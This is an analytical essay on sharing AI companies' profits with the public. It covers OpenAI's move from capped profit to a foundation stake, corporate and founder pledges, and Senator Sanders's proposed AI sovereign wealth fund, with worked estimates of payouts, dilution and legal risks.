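OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money for computing power, and capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this "capped-profit" model as a precedent for the Windfall Clause.

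The profit cap cost OpenAI almost nothing while it had no profits, but it became expensive when the company needed far more capital. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't adopt a new structure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Keeping the old structure could therefore have cost OpenAI $10 billion in investment, long before any windfall.

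OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. It received a 26% stake and a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The stake was worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most human work.

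OpenAI's nonprofit was owed any profits above the cap and also controlled the company that owed them, so it could agree to the exchange. OpenAI therefore did not break a contract in the way that critics of the Windfall Clause fear.

### What the nonprofit gave up and gained

OpenAI has not published the total of its investors' caps, so the table uses a hypothetical $1 trillion. It compares what the nonprofit would have received under the cap with what 26% of the company would bring it, leaving out the warrant and any later sale of shares.

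| Total paid to owners over time | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the shares than under the cap until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if OpenAI becomes as rich as the cap's designers imagined. At $10 trillion, replacing the cap with shares moves $6.4 trillion from the nonprofit to investors.

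Whether it was a good exchange depends on how likely that outcome is. Suppose OpenAI will eventually pay its owners either $500 billion or $10 trillion, and let $p$ be the chance of the larger sum. In billions of dollars, the cap was worth more on average if

$$9{,}000\,p > 130\,(1-p) + 2{,}600\,p,$$

which is true when $p$ is above 2%. A charity could still reasonably prefer the shares, because it can use a certain $130 billion to do good now.

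The cap was also weaker than it looked. The press reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, or about sixfold in ten years. If the caps had reached $6 trillion, the threshold for $p$ would be 8.5%. OpenAI might also have been worth less if investors had withheld money. The warrant narrows the gap too, because it gives the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, though OpenAI has not said how many.

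Dilution works in the other direction. When OpenAI issues new shares, the Foundation's share of the company shrinks unless it buys enough of them. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the Foundation bought none of those shares, its 26% stake fell to about 22%, though the stake's value rose to around $190 billion. At 22%, the Foundation would receive $2.2 trillion in the table's last row, $400 billion less than at 26%.

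### The attorneys general and Musk's lawsuit

In the United States, the state attorney general usually enforces a charity's promises to the public. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it is registered there, and California's because it operates there. In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its for-profit company from the nonprofit's control entirely, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. Both offices then reviewed the new structure, and Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* describes months of scrutiny and concessions before the deal closed.

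The attorneys general obtained conditions on control and safety, including a Foundation committee's power to stop a model's release. They did not insist on the profit cap. This is better oversight than O'Keefe and colleagues expected from such officials, but an attorney general has to weigh the trillions a charity might receive against the risk of driving a large employer out of the state.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued to enforce its original purpose, seeking $150 billion over its move away from the nonprofit model. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not decide whether 26% was a fair price for the cap.

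### What the Foundation has spent

The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, $140.2 billion of it in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of those holdings. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report.

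The 2025 figure is a poor guide to the future, since the Foundation had held its new shares for only two months. The 2026 grants are still small compared with its wealth. American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation, although the rule does not apply to every charity. The Foundation must also sell shares or receive dividends before it can spend most of its wealth. The grants approved by December 2026 came to about 4% of the initial $25 billion commitment that Taylor announced for curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks.

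### Pledges by other companies and founders

When Google went public in 2004, it said it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues record that it kept this promise the next year. The promise was small and came due quickly, so Google had little reason to break it.

Personal pledges can be much larger. Under the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett started, billionaires make a non-binding promise to donate more than half of their wealth. The Founders Pledge is a binding commitment by technology entrepreneurs to donate a chosen percentage of what they make from selling their companies.

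In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all of its co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. The founders have not published a contract that would let a charity sue to enforce their pledge. Employees may be able to enforce the matching promise if it is in their terms of employment. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its founders will soon be able to sell theirs easily, and outsiders will be able to see whether they give the money away.

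| Promise | Who can enforce it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The distributor, under a contract | No known signatory |
| OpenAI's profit cap | The nonprofit and state attorneys general | Removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | The Foundation, as their owner | Kept, but diluted by new shares |
| Google's 1% | Nobody named | Begun in 2005 |
| Giving Pledge | Nobody | Depends on each donor |
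| Founders Pledge | The charity, under a contract | Depends on each sale |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | Nobody known | Too early to judge |

Companies sometimes keep voluntary promises that no one enforces. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the safety promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a secretive company may have done more than its score suggests. Keeping these promises also cost far less than giving away a tenth of a windfall would.

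The Foundation's shares are harder to take back than a pledge, though a legislature could still cancel them, as Papua New Guinea's parliament did with PNGSDP's mine shares.

### No named share for input suppliers

Neither the Windfall Clause nor OpenAI's cap named input suppliers as recipients. The shorter 2019 conference version of *The Windfall Clause* says that the money should benefit humanity broadly, with special attention to the harm AI causes. The 2020 report comes closest to the suppliers' argument when it says that the public subsidises AI through basic research and the education of engineers, and deserves to recover some of that investment. *Democratising AI* (2023) connects profit sharing to the human labour and creativity behind training data, but does not derive a right to payment from that connection.

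Under either the Windfall Clause or OpenAI's profit cap, an author or data worker would benefit only as a member of the public. She could not sue for a share, and under the Global Wellbeing fund the money would probably go to malaria prevention before it went to her. A company that kept either promise would still owe its suppliers, who could demand royalties or damages.

A future clause could reserve part of the money for suppliers and name a body that could sue on their behalf. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly suggests using tax revenue for a compensation fund for authors whose copyrighted works AI companies used in training. It notes that for the money to reach them, the law should generally earmark it.

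A tenth of the $170.8 billion payment calculated above would be about $17 billion a year, more than eleven times the Anthropic settlement. But with world output at $120 trillion, a developer earning $100 billion a year would owe its suppliers nothing under the Clause.

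## Proposals for public ownership of AI shares

The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap would have paid the public only after a company became extraordinarily rich. A government could instead acquire shares in AI companies now and collect whatever the shares later earn. In 2026 OpenAI, President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all spoke in favour of this, but in very different amounts. OpenAI has discussed giving up 5% of its shares, which might pay each American about $6 a year. Sanders wants half of every large AI company, which he expects to pay each American more than $1,000.

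### What the companies proposed

OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would own shares in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and its returns would go directly to citizens. The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't explain how to finance the fund and left that question to policymakers and AI companies. In August OpenAI awarded $1 million to 14 outside projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One of them will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other models, with results due in 2027.

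Sanders overstates what Anthropic wrote when he credits it with a similar proposal. In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), Anthropic listed national funds with AI stakes among nine kinds of policy and added that these were not necessarily its own positions. Its three-stage plan from June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would first have the government let people hold AI shares in existing investment accounts that now allow only index funds. The plan includes wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity only in the last stage, if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. By then AI shares might be worth far more, and their owners would have more reason to resist giving them up.

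OpenAI went further in private, discussing giving the US government 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same percentage into a fund modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. The 30 company deals that the Trump administration had made by July totalled $27 billion, according to Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

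Talks about the Trump administration investing in OpenAI were very preliminary, according to a person familiar with them cited in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Trump had said in June that public stakes would make Americans partners in AI and "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), published in late August.

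OpenAI might make such a gift to win political goodwill or government contracts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Prospect suggests the gift may be a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". The gift could also protect OpenAI from a larger loss. Half of the company is worth $426 billion, so giving away $42.6 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of losing that half by ten percentage points. With Republicans in control of Congress, that chance was probably already below 10%, so goodwill is the more likely motive.

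### How the Sanders bill would work

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would work as follows:

1. A company qualifies if its AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. This covers AI data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robots and models trained with at least $10^{25}$ calculations.
2. A qualifying company that also does other things must split off its AI business within 90 days.
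3. The AI company issues new shares to the Treasury until the government holds half of every class. Existing owners keep their shares, but each share represents half as much of the company.
4. Whenever the company issues more shares, including to employees, it gives the fund an equal number.
5. A seven-member commission votes the fund's shares and places representatives on company boards.
6. Each year Congress may spend 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs.

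The fourth rule would protect the fund from dilution, which has probably already reduced the OpenAI Foundation's percentage stake. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% of its equity instead of 50%.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. Because the fund would own half of each company, this implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion together. Much of that value lies in companies that supply computing power. Nvidia, the chip maker, was worth about $5 trillion in June, so half of it would make up more than a third of the fund. Half of OpenAI would make up 6%.

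About seven in ten Americans supported a transfer of this size in a June survey that Schena cites. But the bill had no sponsor besides Sanders, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the day he introduced it. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed no later action by mid-August. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

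### What each person would receive

Let $V$ be the value of the companies, $s$ the fraction the public owns, $r$ the fraction of the fund paid out each year and $N$ the number of recipients. Each person's yearly payment is

$$D = \frac{r\,s\,V}{N}.$$

The table uses a 5% payout throughout.

| What the fund owns | Value of the fund | Each US resident (340 million) | Each person on Earth (8.2 billion) |
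|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 | $0.26 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $426 billion | $63 | $2.60 |
| 5% of all companies in the Sanders estimate | $700 billion | $103 | $4.27 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $1,029 | $43 |

The annual payment of $1,029 a person is close to Alaska's recent dividend, but the fund may not have the cash to pay it. Its assets would be shares, and the bill bars any payout that would require selling them. For the fund to receive the $350 billion a year it needs from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private owners would receive the other half. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would collect $70 billion, or $206 a person.

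Some companies could pay shareholders nothing for years. *The State Buys In*, an investors' analysis from Universal Asset Owners, puts OpenAI's expected loss in 2026 at roughly $14 billion. The commission might sell shares, since the bill does not clearly forbid it, but the public would then own less of the companies each year unless the commission used the proceeds to buy more.

Congress would also have to approve the spending every year, and could put the money into health care, education or housing instead of cheques. Alaska's dividend shrank after 2016 under a similar arrangement.

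Even the full $350 billion would replace only 3% of the nearly $12 trillion that American workers earned in 2024. Prospect uses this figure to argue that such funds are too small to make up for lost jobs. A cheque for everyone is a poor form of unemployment insurance, since most of the money would go to people who still had work. It works better as a way of sharing profits, because the payments would grow with the companies. But the companies would have to be worth $136 trillion, more than the world's yearly output, for the payments to reach $10,000 a person.

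### Humanity's work, Americans' money

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders bases his claim on AI being built from "our collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations. The bill's findings add that companies "essentially" stole the work of hundreds of millions of people and that the resulting wealth "must benefit humanity", though the payments would go to people in the United States.

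The bill, like Raghavan and Schneier's AI dividend, would leave out foreign authors and data workers and pay a full share to Americans who supplied none of AI's inputs. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* criticizes central funds in general for ignoring who took risks or created value, and calls for payments to workers, communities and content creators.

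Paying all Americans equally is defensible, given the legal and practical obstacles to paying people by contribution. Excluding foreigners is harder to defend on the bill's own grounds, because the argument from collective work gives Americans no special claim. Sanders could argue instead that American voters will bear AI's effects on American jobs and that Congress has a duty to them first, which would justify the payments without appealing to the books and songs people contributed.

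If the fund paid everyone on Earth the same amount, each American's cheque would fall from $1,029 to $43. Reserving only a tenth of the payout for people abroad would cost each American $103 and provide $35 billion a year, 35 times what governments hoped to raise for the Cali Fund.

The argument from inputs is also weaker for chip makers, since Nvidia earned its value by designing processors rather than by training models on people's writing. Sanders can reply that Nvidia would sell fewer processors without AI models, which need that writing.

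Public ownership could put the government's interests in conflict with suppliers'. The bill does not settle copyright claims, so authors could still sue. But if the fund had owned half of Anthropic, the public would in effect have paid $750 million of the $1.5 billion book settlement. Sharing such costs would give Congress a financial reason to keep copyright law favourable to AI companies.

### A government that owns what it regulates

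The same conflict affects safety rules. Axios points out that under OpenAI's proposal, the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The talks became public days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6. If the fund owned half of the companies, a safety rule that cut their value by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion and eventually cost each American about $103 a year.

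But the government already profits when AI companies do, because it taxes them. The federal corporate tax takes $21 of each $100 in profit. If the company paid out the rest, a 5% stake would bring the government's total to about $25, and a 50% stake to $60.50. OpenAI's offer would therefore add slightly to a conflict that already exists, while the Sanders bill would nearly triple it.

Sanders tries to remove the conflict by requiring the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency rather than profit. Its board representatives could put these goals ahead of the company's earnings without being sued. This would reduce the conflict in the boardroom but do less to reduce it among voters, who would notice a cut in their payments sooner than an improvement in the safety of AI models.

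### Who would control the votes

The president would nominate the seven commissioners from four lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three supplied by the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but if one party held the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would choose every nominee. Commissioners would serve five years, could not own AI shares and could not work for an AI company for five years afterwards.

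The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court has narrowed such protections at other agencies since 2020, so this one may not hold. A president who controlled the commission would have half the votes in companies whose chatbots answer people's questions about politics. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, but that rule would not cover informal requests from board members.

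Non-voting shares would avoid this danger and still pay dividends. But Sanders wants the votes in order to block decisions that hurt the public. Half the votes would be enough to block a motion that needs a majority, but not to pass one.

### What happens if AI shares fall

Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if valuations drop. This is true in the narrow sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but recipients would lose income. The payout depends on the fund's average value over one year, whereas Alaska uses a five-year average. If AI shares fell by 40% and stayed there, the payment under the bill would drop from $1,029 to about $617 within two years. With a five-year average, it would still be about $947 in the first full year after the fall.

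The fund would also hold shares in only one industry. Norway spreads its oil money across thousands of foreign companies, and OpenAI's April paper recommended diversified assets too. According to the Congressional Research Service, AI-related companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A crash in AI shares would therefore reduce the dividend at the same time as pensions and tax revenue.

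### Courts and investors

Norway financed its fund with petroleum revenue and Canada financed its pension fund with contributions from workers and employers, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. The Hoover Institution says it is uncertain whether that is legally possible. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders may challenge it.

One likely ground for a legal challenge is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. Sanders calls the transfer an excise tax, and Congress has wide power to tax. But taxpayers normally pay in money, and he would require payment in shares. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a programme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking. Letting companies choose between cash and shares would make the levy look more like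 a tax, although a company such as OpenAI could not raise $426 billion in cash.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the bill "a war on building startups in America", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. Each new company would owe half its shares once its AI sales passed $200 million. The owners of a start-up worth $3 billion at that point would lose $1.5 billion, so some founders would sell the company first or hold back its growth. Economists often argue that a tax on existing wealth does little harm to future effort, provided that nobody expects it again, but founders would expect this one.

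The rule against dilution would discourage investment even after that. Suppose a company worth $V$ raises $K$ by selling shares, and each dollar raised creates $m$ dollars of value. The fund keeps half of the enlarged company, and the new investors need shares worth $K$. The private owners who were there before gain only if

$$\frac{V + mK}{2} - K > \frac{V}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m > 2.$$

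An ordinary company can raise money for any project that creates more than a dollar of value per dollar spent, but under this proposal the project would have to create more than two dollars. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March would have given the government an extra $61 billion at the existing owners' expense. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but young companies have few profits and often cannot borrow cheaply. Congress could exempt shares sold at full price, but the public's percentage would then shrink.

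Analysts also warned that companies would move abroad, according to The Center Square. Under the bill, a company that moved would still count as American if its old shareholders held more than half of the new company, or if it kept its management and at least a quarter of its staff or income in the United States. Because these rules are aimed at companies that leave, a founder could still start a new company abroad, for example in Toronto, where American officials would have much more trouble collecting half the shares.

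### Public AI instead of public shares

Bruce Schneier, who proposed equal dividends for Americans in 2023, rejects the share plan. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) agree with the senator's goals but think ownership would turn the government into an ally of the companies. If the public owned half of Nvidia, they argue, the fund's managers would push chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They suspect that AI billionaires like the idea because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares.

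They cite Norway, whose fund owns large stakes in oil companies but has not made them greener, while dependence on those companies has held back the country's climate policy. This evidence also counts against their remedy, because Norway depends on oil mainly through taxes and state-owned fields. A government that relied on taxing AI would also have a reason to protect the industry.

Sanders and Schneier would use separate policies to share the money from AI and to influence how companies behave. Governments would share the money through taxes, for example on data centres' energy use, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, or on the tokens (pieces of text) that models process. They would influence companies by building an "AI Public Option", a publicly run model that private products would have to match or beat to win customers. Sanders and Schneier point to Apertus, a language model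 that Swiss public institutions built with suitably licensed data on public supercomputers, but concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models.

That gap limits how much pressure a public model can put on commercial sellers. American companies were on course to invest close to $600 billion in AI in 2026, and no government is likely to spend as much on a public model. A cheaper model could still be good enough for schools, translation and government offices, and commercial sellers would then have to offer something better or charge less.

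A public model pays nobody, so it would not satisfy an author who wants royalties, but it could benefit people whom an American fund would exclude. The Swiss published Apertus openly, so a school in Nairobi can use it without being listed as a recipient. This access is a non-monetary benefit, like the sharing of research results under the Nagoya Protocol, and it helps most where people have computers and the skills to use them.

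### Shares now or taxes later

Handing over shares early removes the later temptation to break a promise. If OpenAI's value grew tenfold, a 5% stake would be worth $426 billion, and owners who had only promised that stake would have ten times as much to gain by backing out.

A tax on profits, like the Windfall Clause, brings in nothing while a company reports no profit. OpenAI would owe little or nothing for 2026 despite its $852 billion valuation. In Anthropic's 2025 list, the tax scholar David Gamage observes that companies can manipulate reported income and that taxes on wealth require someone to value the assets. A transfer of half the shares avoids both problems because the public would own half the company regardless of its reported income or valuation. The Treasury would need a valuation only to set the yearly payout.

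Charges on energy or tokens are harder to avoid, since even a company losing money has to pay them. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Anthropic also describes, think a token tax suits an economy in which people are still the main consumers. If AI systems came to use much of the economy's resources, Korinek and Lockwood would tax computing hardware instead.

Congress can undo either a tax on profits or public ownership of shares with an ordinary law. In 2017 it cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which reduced the government's claim on profits by two-fifths. Giving up $7 trillion in shares would be more conspicuous than a rate cut, and millions of people expecting payouts might oppose it. But Congress could redirect the payouts quietly in a budget, or sell the shares cheaply to a president's allies. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's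 fund, while the Sanders bill has no such protection.

Another advantage of taxes is that governments outside the United States can use them. Kenya can tax what Kenyans pay for ChatGPT and could spend the money on its own data workers, but it cannot make an American company issue it shares.
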